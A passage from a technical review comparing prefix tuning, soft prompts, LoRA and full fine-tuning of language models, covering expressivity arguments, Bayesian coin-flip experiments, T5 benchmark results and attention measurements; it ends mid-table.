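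The paper is unclear about the depth of the model. Both the 2023 and published versions describe the model in the combination experiment as having 40 layers and the model in the LoRA test as having 4, pretrained "in the exact same way". They may be two models, in which case the prefix failed at both depths, or the 40 may be a misprint for 4. The matching parameter budgets don't settle which explanation is right, because both counts grow in proportion to the number of layers. The failure would be more surprising in a 40-layer model, where the prefix would have 480 vectors and many frozen layers to work with.

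In 2023, Petrov and colleagues wrote that the prefix failed on this task because "it required novel attention patterns". They removed that clause from the published version, and their LoRA result supports the removal. LoRA on the MLPs can change attention only by changing the inputs to later layers, which a prefix can also change. The frozen attention matrices were therefore sufficient for counting, given the right processing between the attention layers.

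LoRA has an advantage over a prefix in changing the MLP's hidden units individually. An MLP usually has more hidden units than the residual stream has dimensions, commonly four times as many. A prefix can shift the units' inputs only by shifting the stream, which moves many of them together. For example, suppose one stream dimension feeds four units through the weights 1, 1, 2 and −1. Adding 0.5 to the stream shifts the units' inputs by 0.5, 0.5, 1 and −0.5, and no prefix can shift the first unit's input without shifting the rest. A rank-one correction to the MLP's first matrix can do that, and it can make the size of the shift depend on a trained feature of the content. LoRA can therefore give individual units new functions, whereas a prefix is limited to the functions that the frozen units compute when the stream shifts.

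This would make the failure a matter of expressivity in the MLPs rather than in attention. But a 20-vector prefix might have worked, or a working 12-vector prefix might exist that training missed. Testing longer prefixes and more varied starting points would help separate these explanations. So would a LoRA correction to the query and key matrices alone, which would show how much new attention patterns can contribute to the task.

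Petrov and colleagues conclude from the test that prefix tuning would not be parameter-efficient even if it could approximate every function. One task is not enough to support such a general conclusion. In the translation experiment by He and colleagues, a short prefix scored higher than a parallel adapter with the same parameter budget. Which method uses its parameters more efficiently seems to depend on the task.

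### Prompting as evidence for a Bayesian predictor

The digit experiments define a model's skills by its list of training tasks. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, from Google DeepMind, has a more exact definition, based on probability. It treats a task as a distribution over sequences, identified by a parameter $\tau$. Pretraining repeatedly draws a $\tau$, generates a sequence from that task and trains the network to predict each next token. If the network is flexible enough and training converges, it predicts as an ideal Bayesian would, averaging the predictions of all the tasks in proportion to how probable each one is given the tokens so far:

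$$\xi(x_n\mid x_{<n})=\int P(x_n\mid x_{<n},\tau)\,P(\tau\mid x_{<n})\,d\tau .$$

A text prompt is then evidence about which task is under way. In the paper's experiments, each task is a coin whose probability of heads, $\tau$, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 during pretraining. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next toss is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, known as Laplace's rule.

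Suppose we want the model to predict a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of 100 tosses with 20 heads gives a prediction of $21/102$, or about 0.206, and further tosses barely change it. The best six-toss prompt has one head and five tails, which gives $2/8=0.25$, and if the next real toss is a head, the prediction jumps to $3/9$. In general, a long enough text prompt exists for any single task to which pretraining gave positive probability. We can therefore define "a skill that the model already has" as a task with positive probability under pretraining, regardless of whether some prompt happened to work.

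Now suppose the target is a mixture of two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Someone picks one at random and tosses only that coin. The ideal predictor starts at 0.5 and quickly approaches 0.2 or 0.8. Its odds in favour of the 0.8 coin are $4^{h-t}$ to 1, where $h$ and $t$ are the numbers of heads and tails. After six heads and five tails, the odds are 4 to 1 and the prediction for heads is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. Laplace's rule gives $7/13$, or about 0.54, for the same tosses.

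No text prompt can turn the ideal coin predictor into the two-coin predictor. The uniform prior is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, and so is the likelihood of any sequence of tosses. The posterior over the coin's bias is proportional to their product, so it is also log-concave and has only one peak. It therefore can't concentrate on 0.2 and 0.8 at once, however long the prompt is.

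This complicates the rule that prompts can combine known skills. The pretrained predictor can handle either coin when given the right prompt for it, but no prompt makes it keep both as options and choose between them. Petrov and colleagues' model succeeded at a different kind of combination, applying one operation after another.

The paper also states that an optimal prompt may not exist for a task that had zero probability in pretraining and requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task. The authors cite Petrov and colleagues' experiments as support. They add that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for models at the current scale, whose training distribution nobody can write down.

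Both limits depend on the pretraining distribution. If pretraining used just two coins, with heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equally many heads and tails would leave the two-peaked belief unchanged. The authors also construct a predictor that runs its prompt as a program and can therefore imitate any computable mixture of coins. They call this construction "very artificial". Like the universality proofs for designed transformers, it shows that some predictor could do this.

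### Testing the account on coin flips

The DeepMind researchers pretrained two small networks on sequences of 100 tosses from random coins. One was a transformer with a single attention layer, four heads and a width of 128. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size state forward. They adapted each network to a target on sequences of 50 tosses and tested it on sequences of 200. They measured regret, the extra prediction error compared with a predictor that knows which coin is in use.

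The researchers compared four kinds of prompt with five ways of changing weights. They tried all $2^6=64$ possible six-token text prompts. The other prompts were trained vectors, either in the two-dimensional token space or, for soft prompts, in the 128-dimensional embedding space. The weight methods were full fine-tuning, rank-4 LoRA on the attention matrices, and training the embedding layer, the output layer or both.

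For the single coin, only a soft prompt, six vectors long, made both networks optimal. They stayed close to optimal well beyond the 50 tosses used in tuning. The search covered every text prompt of the same length, so it is certain that none of them works. A soft prompt can evidently put the network in a state that no six tosses would produce, such as near-certainty that the coin's bias is 0.2.

For the two-coin mixture, soft prompts improved the predictions but did not make either network optimal, and lengthening them from 6 vectors to 25 did not close the gap. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did close it on the transformer. Parameter count is again a poor explanation, since a 25-vector soft prompt has 3,200 trained parameters and rank-4 LoRA on four 128-by-128 matrices has 4,096.

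The Bayesian theory doesn't predict this result for soft prompts, as the authors acknowledge, because soft prompts are not sequences of tosses and so are not evidence about any coin. In a transformer with one attention layer, a soft prompt is equivalent to a prefix, so the limits of the one-head formula apply, but nobody has derived the failure from those limits. The failure is a training result that happens to match the theory for text prompts. Ten repetitions, two architectures and a longer prompt make bad luck an unlikely cause, but there may still be a solution that gradient descent can't find.

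The pretrained networks seem to have the necessary information. When the researchers plotted the networks' internal states, one main direction tracked the number of tosses and the other tracked the ratio of heads to tails. These two quantities determine $h-t$, which is all the two-coin predictor needs. But the frozen layers use them to compute something close to Laplace's rule, and the soft prompt could not make the layers compute the two-coin rule instead. The histogram experiment may have failed in a similar way, because the model had access to the necessary information but processed it wrongly.

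### Soft prompts on untrained networks

The paper's result that is hardest to reconcile with the view that soft prompts elicit skills but cannot teach them comes from networks with no pretraining. The researchers froze the same transformer with random weights and trained only a six-vector soft prompt. The prompted network came close to the ideal predictor for random coins, and fairly close for the two-coin mixture. Its performance degraded rapidly beyond 50 tosses, which suggests that tuning had produced a rule fitted to the sequence lengths it used. Soft prompts had little effect on the LSTM with random weights.

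The attention formula suggests why the transformer does so well. If a head with random weights gives every position roughly equal attention, and we ignore position encodings, its output after $n$ tosses with $h$ heads is

$$\frac{n_S\,\mu+h\,v_H+(n-h)\,v_T}{n_S+n},$$

where $v_H$ and $v_T$ are the value vectors for heads and tails, and $\mu$ is the average value vector of the prompt. Laplace's rule, $(1+h)/(2+n)$, has the same form. It amounts to adding two imaginary tosses, one head and one tail, to the real ones. The soft prompt can play the part of the imaginary tosses, and the head does the counting simply because softmax attention takes averages. An LSTM with random weights has no averaging step of this kind and would have to preserve the counts in its state, which may be why prompting it had so little effect.

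So the untrained transformer already had much of what the task requires. The authors conclude that fairly complex algorithms are "easily available" in the random network. The claim that prompts only elicit becomes circular, as described earlier, if this counts as eliciting. But if eliciting means using something the model learned in pretraining, this soft prompt did more than elicit.

Other work shows that results on random networks depend heavily on the task. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* reports that Zhong and Andreas (2024) adapted untrained transformers to algorithmic tasks by training only the embedding and output layers, and found it important to train both. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prefixes to test what information GPT-2 encodes. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the prefixes barely beat a baseline that always gives the most common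 label, and seem to have learned little more than which label that was. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors did better. On the pretrained GPT-2, the prefixes matched or outperformed these classifiers. The prefixes therefore depended more on what pretraining had put into the weights than the classifiers did.

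## Benchmark comparisons with full fine-tuning across model sizes

The controlled experiments used transformers trained on a handful of tasks at most. For models pretrained on ordinary text, most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, where researchers adapt the same model in several ways and compare the scores. In the best-known comparison, by Lester and colleagues, soft prompts scored lower than full fine-tuning on smaller models but matched it at 11 billion parameters.

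### T5 at five sizes

Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on five sizes of T5, using SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight English tasks. These include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and CB) and picking the likelier cause or effect of an event (COPA). For each task they trained a prompt of 100 vectors for 30,000 steps. They also fine-tuned all the weights, either on one task at a time or on all the tasks together. They used a similar number of trial runs to find good training settings for prompts (40) and for single-task fine-tuning (37).

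They plotted most of their scores without giving the numbers, but *SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) reports numbers for the same comparison, each averaged over the eight tasks.

| T5 size | Parameters | Full fine-tuning | Soft prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77 million | 62.8 | 59.8 | 3.0 |
| Base | 248 million | 73.7 | 63.1 | 10.6 |
| Large | 783 million | 81.3 | 74.5 | 6.8 |
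| XL | 2.8 billion | 83.1 | 79.2 | 3.9 |
| XXL | 11 billion | 89.9 | 88.8 | 1.1 |

The gap with full fine-tuning shrinks steadily from T5-Base upwards. It is also small for T5-Small, probably because that model does these tasks poorly with either method.

At 11 billion parameters, whether the methods tie depends on which runs you compare. The soft prompt scores 1.1 points below full fine-tuning in this table, but Lester and colleagues also trained five XXL prompts per task for another experiment, and those averaged 90.5, slightly above full fine-tuning. Differences this small don't mean much on SuperGLUE, because some of its validation sets are tiny. The CB set has 56 examples, so one more correct answer there raises the SuperGLUE average by about 0.2 points.

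Soft prompts did far better than text prompts. T5-Large with a soft prompt beat the largest GPT-3 with a text prompt containing worked examples, even though GPT-3 was over 220 times its size. Lester and colleagues also tried GPT-3's text prompts on T5, with poor results. A frozen model can evidently have considerable ability that an ordinary text prompt doesn't bring out.

### Prompt length and initialisation

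The XXL model also performed well with design choices that hurt the smaller models. Lester and colleagues tried prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most model sizes needed more than one vector to do well, but XXL scored well with just one. Going beyond 20 vectors brought only small gains.

"The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning" compared prompts initialised with random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the task's answer labels. Starting from the labels worked best. The differences were large on small models and disappeared at XXL. The starting point affects which prompt training finds, but not which prompts are possible, so at least some of prompt tuning's weakness on small models comes from optimisation.

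### Models that had only filled gaps

T5's original pretraining task, span corruption, made soft prompts harder to use. The task replaces stretches of text with markers, and the model has to output each marker followed by the missing words. If "on the" is missing from "the cat sat on the mat", the correct output starts with the marker, followed by "on the".

A model trained only in this way has been given only text with markers, and every output it learned to produce began with one. Lester and colleagues suspected that it would be hard to get such a model to answer "true" or "false" with a prompt. They tried three versions: the original model, the original model with a marker added to the start of every target answer, and the original model trained for up to 100,000 more steps to continue ordinary text. The soft prompts in the table above used the third version.

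Only two of the five model sizes worked well after pretraining with span corruption alone, and Small beat Base, Large and XL. On many tasks the mid-sized models scored 0% because they never produced a valid label, instead copying pieces of the input or producing nothing. Scores varied little across three runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the failures.

A tendency like this is hard for a soft prompt to override. Suppose the pretrained decoder scores a marker 10 points above "true" at the start of every output. Full fine-tuning can lower the marker's score directly by changing the matrix that produces the token scores. With a soft prompt that matrix stays frozen, so the prompt has to change the vector that enters it by enough to overcome the 10-point gap on every input. In T5, the prompt enters at the encoder, so it can affect that vector only through many frozen layers.

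The opening marker can't be the whole problem, though, because adding it to the target answers barely helped. The copied passages may come from another behavior learned from gap-filling. A soft prompt alone was enough to overcome these behaviors in XXL, so they don't always prevent soft prompts from working.

Training all the weights further, for 10% as many steps as the original pretraining, fixed the problem at the other sizes. This training was done once for all tasks and used no task labels, so it probably changed how the model processes input and produces output more than the knowledge stored in its weights. A prompt can therefore fail on a model that has the relevant skill, only because the frozen weights strongly favour another kind of output.

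### Better prompts for small models

Vu and colleagues showed that a soft prompt can close most of the 10.6-point gap at T5-Base. Their method, SPoT (soft prompt transfer), trains a prompt on other tasks and then uses it as the starting point for the target task. The model stays frozen and the prompt still has 100 vectors, so ordinary prompt tuning could in principle have found the same prompts. Most of the gap was therefore not due to a limit on what a soft prompt can do with a small model.

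Their main version trained the first prompt on GLUE, an older collection of English tasks. For a fairer comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole model on GLUE before fine-tuning it on each SuperGLUE task.

| T5 size | SPoT | SPoT minus ordinary full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning with GLUE first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.5 | +1.7 | 64.6 |
| Base | 73.2 | −0.5 | 79.2 |
| Large | 82.7 | +1.4 | 84.5 |
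| XL | 88.7 | +5.6 | 88.0 |
| XXL | 91.2 | +1.3 | 90.1 |

At the Base size, there was a prompt that scored about 10 points higher than the one ordinary training had found. Part of the gain came from raising the number of training steps from 30,000 to 262,144, which lifted the ordinary prompt from 63.1 to 66.6. Starting from the GLUE prompt added another 6.6 points.

The main thing missing seems to have been labelled data. Starting from a prompt trained only on MNLI, a GLUE task with 393,000 sentence pairs, brought Base to 72.6. Starting from a prompt trained on SuperGLUE's own tasks brought no gain, which Vu and colleagues attribute to the small size of those datasets.

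These results show that soft prompts don't need a very large model to match ordinary full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning can also use the extra data. When the model was fully fine-tuned on GLUE first, it beat SPoT by 6 points at Base and 1.8 at Large. The gap could reflect a limit on what soft prompts can do at those sizes, or there could be better prompts that training with SPoT also failed to find.

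### Vectors in every layer

In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) closed most of the gap on small models by training a prefix instead of a soft prompt. They tested models with 335 million to 10 billion parameters.

On BoolQ, RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) scored 86.9 with full fine-tuning, 84.8 with a prefix and 62.3 with a soft prompt. About 62% of BoolQ's validation questions have the answer "yes", so always answering "yes" would score about as well as the soft prompt. On a 10-billion-parameter model, all three methods scored between 88.7 and 88.8.

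The difference was larger on SQuAD, where the model has to mark the words in a passage that answer a question. RoBERTa-large scored 94.6 with full fine-tuning, 94.4 with a prefix and 12.0 with a soft prompt. On BERT-large, a model of similar size, the prefix fell further behind, scoring 86.0 against 91.1 for full fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues argue that prefixes do better because they have more trained parameters and act more directly on the model's output. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that the soft prompts lacked expressivity, since the prefixes may have been easier to train. All the models in the study are bidirectional, and in such models a prefix can't necessarily reproduce what a soft prompt does.

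Liu and colleagues also varied which layers got a prefix. On RTE, using prefixes only in layers 17 to 24 of BERT-large did almost as well as using them in all 24. Those prefixes can't affect what the first 16 layers compute, so the pretrained model's representation of the two sentences at layer 16 must have been nearly sufficient for the task, and the prefixes only had to change how the later layers used it. This is good evidence, at least for RTE, that the prefixes elicit abilities the pretrained model already has.

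### Where soft prompts and prefixes fall behind

Prefix tuning works less well when the model has to write long outputs. He et al. compared it with full fine-tuning on two classification tasks and two text-generation tasks. On classification, prefix tuning was close behind, scoring 86.3 on MNLI and 94.0 on film-review sentiment, compared with 87.6 and 94.6 for full fine-tuning.

On news summarisation, full fine-tuning scored 21.9 on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in pairs of words, while prefix tuning scored 20.5 and a soft prompt scored 16.0. On English-to-Romanian translation, they scored 37.3, 35.6 and 21.0 BLEU respectively.

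Longer prefixes stopped helping after a point. Extra parameters helped more in trained modules attached to the MLPs than in changes to attention, and combining such modules with a short prefix matched full fine-tuning on both writing tasks. This fits the digit-counting experiment, where a small correction to the MLPs succeeded but a prefix failed.

The translation result also shows how hard it is to define a new skill. The model was pretrained to repair corrupted text in many languages, not to translate, yet a prefix came within 1.7 BLEU of full fine-tuning. The prefix may have taught the model to translate, or the model may have already gained most of that skill by learning to represent both languages.

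*Delta Tuning* tested T5-Base on over 100 tasks. Full fine-tuning averaged 68.0, LoRA 66.1, prefix tuning 64.1 and soft prompts 48.8.

The soft prompt average is weak evidence about expressivity, because many of the runs seem to have failed outright. On six grammar tests with two options each, soft prompts scored between 46% and 55%, while prefixes, LoRA and full fine-tuning all scored 100%. On MNLI, which has three possible answers, the soft prompt scored 35%. In another experiment in the same paper, also with T5-Base, a soft prompt with about a tenth as many parameters reached 82% on MNLI.

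Prefixes did much better on average, but they fell far behind on a few tasks:

| Task | Soft prompt | Prefix | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 88.4 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 61.3 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| English to written sign-language glosses | 15.8 | 47.7 | 73.7 | 92.9 |
| Common-sense facts from ConceptNet | 15.3 | 22.6 | 35.0 | 70.3 |
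| Trivia questions (Freebase QA) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 23.5 |

The last three tasks require an unusual output language or facts that T5-Base may not have stored. Prefixes should do badly on such tasks if they can only elicit skills and knowledge the model already has.

But LoRA also did badly on the two fact tasks, even though here it changed the query matrices and could alter the relative attention pattern. Fixed attention patterns therefore can't be the main explanation for those gaps. The prefixes had only five vectors per layer and LoRA had a rank of 8, so longer prefixes or a higher rank might have narrowed the gaps.

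### Writing in a formal language

In *The Power of Prompt Tuning for Low-Resource Semantic Parsing*, Schucher, Reddy and de Vries (2021) separated the difficulty of understanding a request from the difficulty of writing in an unfamiliar format. In semantic parsing, a model turns a request into a query that a computer can run. They trained T5 to write the same queries either in a formal language of nested function calls or in stilted English, where "which players are not point guards" becomes "player whose position is not point guard". They used 200 training examples for each subject area and scored the models by the percentage of queries that gave the right result.

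| T5 size | Formal, full fine-tuning | Formal, soft prompt | English, full fine-tuning | English, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.1 | 46.3 | 64.0 | 63.8 |
| Base | 65.5 | 59.6 | 66.8 | 66.0 |
| Large | 66.1 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 72.3 |
| XL | 64.7 | 70.9 | 68.9 | 74.3 |

T5-Small scored about as well with a soft prompt as with full fine-tuning when the output was in English, which shows that the soft prompt was about as effective for interpreting the requests. When the same queries had to be written in a formal representation, the score fell by 17.5 points with the soft prompt but did not fall with full fine-tuning. At XL size, the soft prompt's drop was only 3.4 points. An unfamiliar output format therefore seriously hinders soft prompts on a small model, but much less so on a large one.

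Soft prompts beat full fine-tuning on the two larger models. This probably doesn't mean they are more expressive. Full fine-tuning barely improved with model size in the formal language, and 200 examples may be too few to train billions of weights well. Schucher and colleagues found the same pattern on a second dataset, TOPv2, where the soft prompt's lead on T5-Large shrank from 15 points to 5 as the number of examples per label rose from 10 to 500.

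They also replaced the labels in TOPv2's weather queries with new tokens that the model had never seen in pretraining, and gave these tokens random embeddings that stayed untrained. With 500 examples per label, this change lowered T5-Large's score from 85% to 83% and T5-Small's from 72% to 48%.

The soft prompt must therefore have specified which token stood for which label. Matching the 18 labels to 18 tokens takes about 53 bits of information, which T5-Large's frozen weights could not have contained. The model learned a little from the prompt, namely arbitrary names for categories it could probably already tell apart. This is much less than learning a new way to process text.

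### Comparisons on decoder-only models

Most language models today are decoder-only, unlike T5, and recent comparisons on them have had mixed results. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B using English data and tested them in other languages. Prefixes beat LoRA by up to 4 to 6%. LoRA was limited to rank 4 so that both methods trained a similar number of parameters.

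This kind of test may favour methods that change less of the model. Lester and colleagues saw something similar when they trained T5 to answer questions about Wikipedia and tested it on other texts. On questions from textbooks, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3. On another set of questions about Wikipedia, full fine-tuning was ahead by 1.8 points. Freezing the weights seems to keep a model from learning quirks of its training data, which is useful but different from being able to learn new skills.

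Mathematics looks harder for methods that train few parameters. *TLoRA* (2026) tested the 2023 model LLaMA2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning scored 52.3% and standard LoRA 44.8%, but TLoRA, a modified form of LoRA, scored 56.3%. Full fine-tuning could in principle have produced the same weights as TLoRA, so its lower score must come from training or generalisation.

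*Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) suggests that LoRA may suit subjects such as mathematics, which need knowledge unlike that in pretraining, while prompt tuning may suit tasks the model can already partly handle. This is practical advice, not an experimental finding, but it matches the idea that prompt tuning "elicits but cannot teach". Some researchers have instead redesigned the prefix. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), for example, moves it outside the attention calculation.

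These results compare prefixes with LoRA, or LoRA with full fine-tuning, so they do not show whether soft prompts catch up with full fine-tuning as current decoder-only models grow. The tie at 11 billion parameters therefore remains a finding about T5 on SuperGLUE. The semantic parsing results support the trend that soft prompts become more competitive with size, but they also come from T5.

### What a tie on SuperGLUE can show

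If a model with a soft prompt ties with a fully fine-tuned model on a benchmark, some setting of the soft prompt is good enough for that score, but the two models may still compute different functions. Two models that each answer 90% of the questions correctly could disagree on as many as 20% of them.

A tie also can't show that soft prompts teach a model new skills if, as suggested earlier, the tasks need only skills from pretraining. COPA seems to be such a task. The XXL prompts averaged 98.8% on it with only 400 training examples, which are too few to teach a model that much about causes and effects, so nearly all of the knowledge must come from pretraining.

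The effect of size fits this explanation, since a larger model has learned more in pretraining that a prompt can elicit. *Delta Tuning* found that other methods also improved with size on three classification tasks. At 11 billion parameters, even training a random selection of the model's components did very well. A large model evidently needs little adjustment for such tasks, and many kinds of small adjustment work. However, the same trend would appear if prompts could teach a model something new, because a larger model also has longer prompt vectors and more frozen parameters for them to act on.

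A better test would use a task where full fine-tuning clearly has to add something to the pretrained model. ConceptNet is a candidate, since full fine-tuning reached 70% and prefixes only 23%. But such a gap does not necessarily show a limit. On SuperGLUE, most of a 10-point gap for T5-Base disappeared once Vu and colleagues gave the prompt better initialization and more training.

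## Measurements of attention inside tuned language models

Benchmark scores measure how well a tuned model performs but rarely show why it fails. Two research groups have studied the attention weights of tuned models to find out why. Petrov and colleagues checked their one-layer result in LLaMA and measured how a trained prefix in GPT-2 divides attention among its own vectors. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Haonan Wang and colleagues examined deeper layers of newer models, found that prefixes do change attention there, and gave a different explanation for poor results.

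### The one-layer result in LLaMA

Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA a one-vector prefix and recorded the twelfth attention head in its first layer as the model read a single example from a table-to-text dataset. When they rescaled the attention weights on the content to sum to one, the weights matched the head's attention without a prefix. They also used the formula to predict the head's outputs, shrinking the original outputs and adding the prefix's value vector, and the predictions matched the recorded outputs.

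The proof guaranteed this match, so a mismatch would have pointed to a bug or an algebra mistake. The plots confirm that the result holds in a real model, but they cover only the first layer and can't show whether the fixed pattern limits what LLaMA can learn.

### How GPT-2 uses a ten-vector prefix

The proof does not determine how different inputs split their attention among several prefix vectors, so it did not settle the result of the GPT-2 measurement in advance. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix on the Emotion dataset, which labels short texts by emotion. They recorded the split at the last input position, where the model predicts the label, and plotted its range across inputs for each of the 12 layers.

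In layer 1 the split hardly varied, so the prefix effectively had one bias direction for all inputs. The split varied slightly more in some other layers. Layer 3 was the main exception, with three vectors whose shares varied widely. The paper concludes that long prefixes don't make full use of their subspace.

Layer 1 is weak evidence for this because the query there depends only on the last token and its position, so no prefix could have made the split respond to the rest of the text. The task also may not have needed a varying bias. If the prefix only has to make the model name an emotion, the same bias can work for every text. The measurement also covers only one prefix, and Petrov and colleagues do not say how they combined the heads in each layer. If they averaged them, opposite changes in different heads would have cancelled out.

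Petrov and colleagues attribute this to the conflict described earlier, between attracting attention and setting the direction of the bias. The conflict could arise because all the heads in a layer share the same prefix vector. In the 12-layer GPT-2, that vector has 768 numbers, and each head computes a 64-number key and a 64-number value from it. For one head, 768 free numbers are normally enough to produce any key together with any value. But the keys and values of a layer's 12 heads add up to 1,536 numbers, so one vector can't set them all independently.

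This explanation fails if training sets the keys and values separately, as in Li and Liang's method, because each prefix position then has all 1,536 numbers. Petrov and colleagues did not test whether such prefixes use more of their subspace. Li and Liang found that summarisation improved until the prefix reached 200 vectors, so the extra vectors helped on that task, while table-to-text performance peaked at 10.

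Longer prefixes did not help with the double histogram, the digit-counting task from the controlled experiments. In an appendix, Petrov and colleagues tried prefixes of 10, 50 and 100 vectors on small models with 4, 16 and 32 layers, and none learned the task. On a related task, which keeps only digits that occur often enough, the 100-vector prefixes reached about 50% in the two deeper models. That task also requires counting, and Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that combining pretrained skills may not fully explain which tasks prefixes can learn.

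The same appendix shows that prefix training can be unreliable. In the 32-layer model, the 10-vector prefix elicited sorting and adding one, which the model had learned in pretraining, but the 50-vector prefix did not. The researchers ran this configuration only once, and the failure almost certainly came from optimisation.

### Changes in deeper layers

Wang and colleagues measured attention at the other end of the network, in the last layer. They tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with 28 possible labels, and used one Reddit comment and one customer query to a bank as test inputs. Like Petrov and colleagues, they removed the attention on the prefix and rescaled the rest. This time the pattern over the content differed considerably from the base model's.

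The two findings are compatible because the cross-layer expansion allows prefixes in lower layers to change attention in higher layers. Both papers use the same formula for a head's output.

Attention maps from two inputs show that prefixes can change attention in a deep model, but not that the changes are typical or useful. The changes may even have little to do with the task. In many language models, the first token is an attention sink, meaning that it attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. A prefix could become the sink instead, and the attention left on the content would then look very different after rescaling. Wang and colleagues leave an analysis of attention sinks to future work.

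They also measured how far tuning moves a model's internal vectors, using a different model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They compared the tuned and untuned versions at layer 18 on questions from TruthfulQA, with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' vectors for the same inputs, after subtracting each model's average vector. With the linear kernel that they used,

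$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that both models arrange the inputs in the same way relative to one another, apart from rotation and overall scale.

| Tuning method | Similarity to the base model |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.998 |
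| PrefixMemory-Tuning | 0.943 |
| Prefix, 16 vectors | 0.880 |
| Prefix, 32 vectors | 0.824 |
| Prefix, 64 vectors | 0.796 |

Because CKA subtracts the averages from the representations, it would stay at exactly 1 if a prefix only added the same vector to every input's representation. The lower scores therefore show that by layer 18 the prefix affects different inputs differently.

These scores may not closely approximate changes in attention, because the frozen MLPs also receive shifted vectors and can change the arrangement of the inputs even where the attention pattern stays the same. Wang and colleagues treat them as a close approximation because the tuning methods add parameters only within attention.

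They also interpret low similarity inconsistently. They take PrefixMemory-Tuning's lower similarity than LoRA's as a sign of expressive power, but suggest that the prefix's even lower similarity may partly explain its poor accuracy. They give no accuracy figures for the 16- and 64-vector prefixes, which would have shown whether larger shifts go with lower accuracy.

### Competition for attention

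The explanation in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* is that the prefix and the input compete for the same attention. In the earlier notation, with $z_{im}$ for the score that position $i$ gives to prefix vector $s_m$, the prefix's total share is

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{n_S}\exp(z_{im})}{\sum_{m=1}^{n_S}\exp(z_{im})+\sum_{j\le i}\exp(z_{ij})}.$$

The corresponding formula in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* leaves the content terms out of the denominator, apparently by mistake, since $\lambda_i$ would then always be 1.

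When the prefix is long compared with the input, $\lambda_i$ tends to be large and the output depends too little on what the user wrote. The prefix has little effect when the input is much longer than it. Wang and colleagues expect this effect to weaken further as models write longer chains of reasoning.

Suppose a prefix has 32 vectors and all content tokens have the same score. The prefix's share then depends on the input's length and on how much higher the prefix vectors score:

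| Content tokens | Share if the prefix scores the same | Share if the prefix scores 4.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 67% | 99% |
| 200 | 14% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 1.6% | about 50% |

Training can compensate for long inputs by raising the prefix's attention scores, but the same prefix will then dominate attention on short inputs. This trade-off is most serious when a model has to handle inputs of very different lengths.

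A prefix can take a large share of attention without erasing the input, because the share can differ between heads and the residual connections bypass attention. Ordinary text prompts also share the softmax with the input, yet models can still answer a question that follows several worked examples many times its length. Competition for attention therefore doesn't by itself explain why prefixes would do badly.

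Neither group reports measuring $\lambda_i$ in both prefixes that work and prefixes that fail, which would be the obvious check. The only plot that includes the prefix's actual share of attention is for a single head in LLaMA's first layer.

### Moving the prefix outside the softmax

Wang and colleagues redesign the prefix in three steps. They first apply separate softmaxes to the prefix and the content and combine the results in fixed proportions. This replaces $\lambda_i$ with a constant, so input length no longer affects the balance between the two.

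Next, they approximate the exponential of a query-key score by a product $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. The prefix's keys and values then combine into one matrix, $\sum_m\phi(k_m)v_m^\top$, which the query reads through $\phi(q)$. Finally, they drop the actual prefix vectors and train a matrix $M$ of that shape directly, without the normalisation or the fixed proportions. The head's output becomes

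$$t'_i=t_i+M^\top\phi(W_Qx_i).$$

In the main experiments, $\phi$ is the ELU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative number $x$ with $e^x-1$. The original output $t_i$ now keeps its full weight, and the module's capacity depends on the size of $M$ instead of the number of prefix vectors. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat the method trains 16.9 million parameters, about as many as rank-32 LoRA. A 32-vector prefix with separate keys and values would train 8.4 million.

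The result is closer to the parallel adapters described earlier than to a prefix. It also has the restriction that Petrov and colleagues emphasise, because the added term depends only on the query at position $i$ and does not change any of that layer's attention weights.

The researchers subtracted the base model's last-layer attention outputs from those of each tuned Qwen model and measured how the differences varied across tokens. The differences varied mostly along a few directions for the 32-vector prefix and along many more for PrefixMemory-Tuning. This agrees with the GPT-2 measurement, although the differences also include effects from earlier layers.

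### Accuracy with one training example per class

The main accuracy test used three classification tasks: labeling emotions in text (GoEmotions), sorting Wikipedia abstracts into 14 topics (DBpedia), and answering questions about dates with six answer options (from BIG-bench). Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and task | PrefixMemory-Tuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
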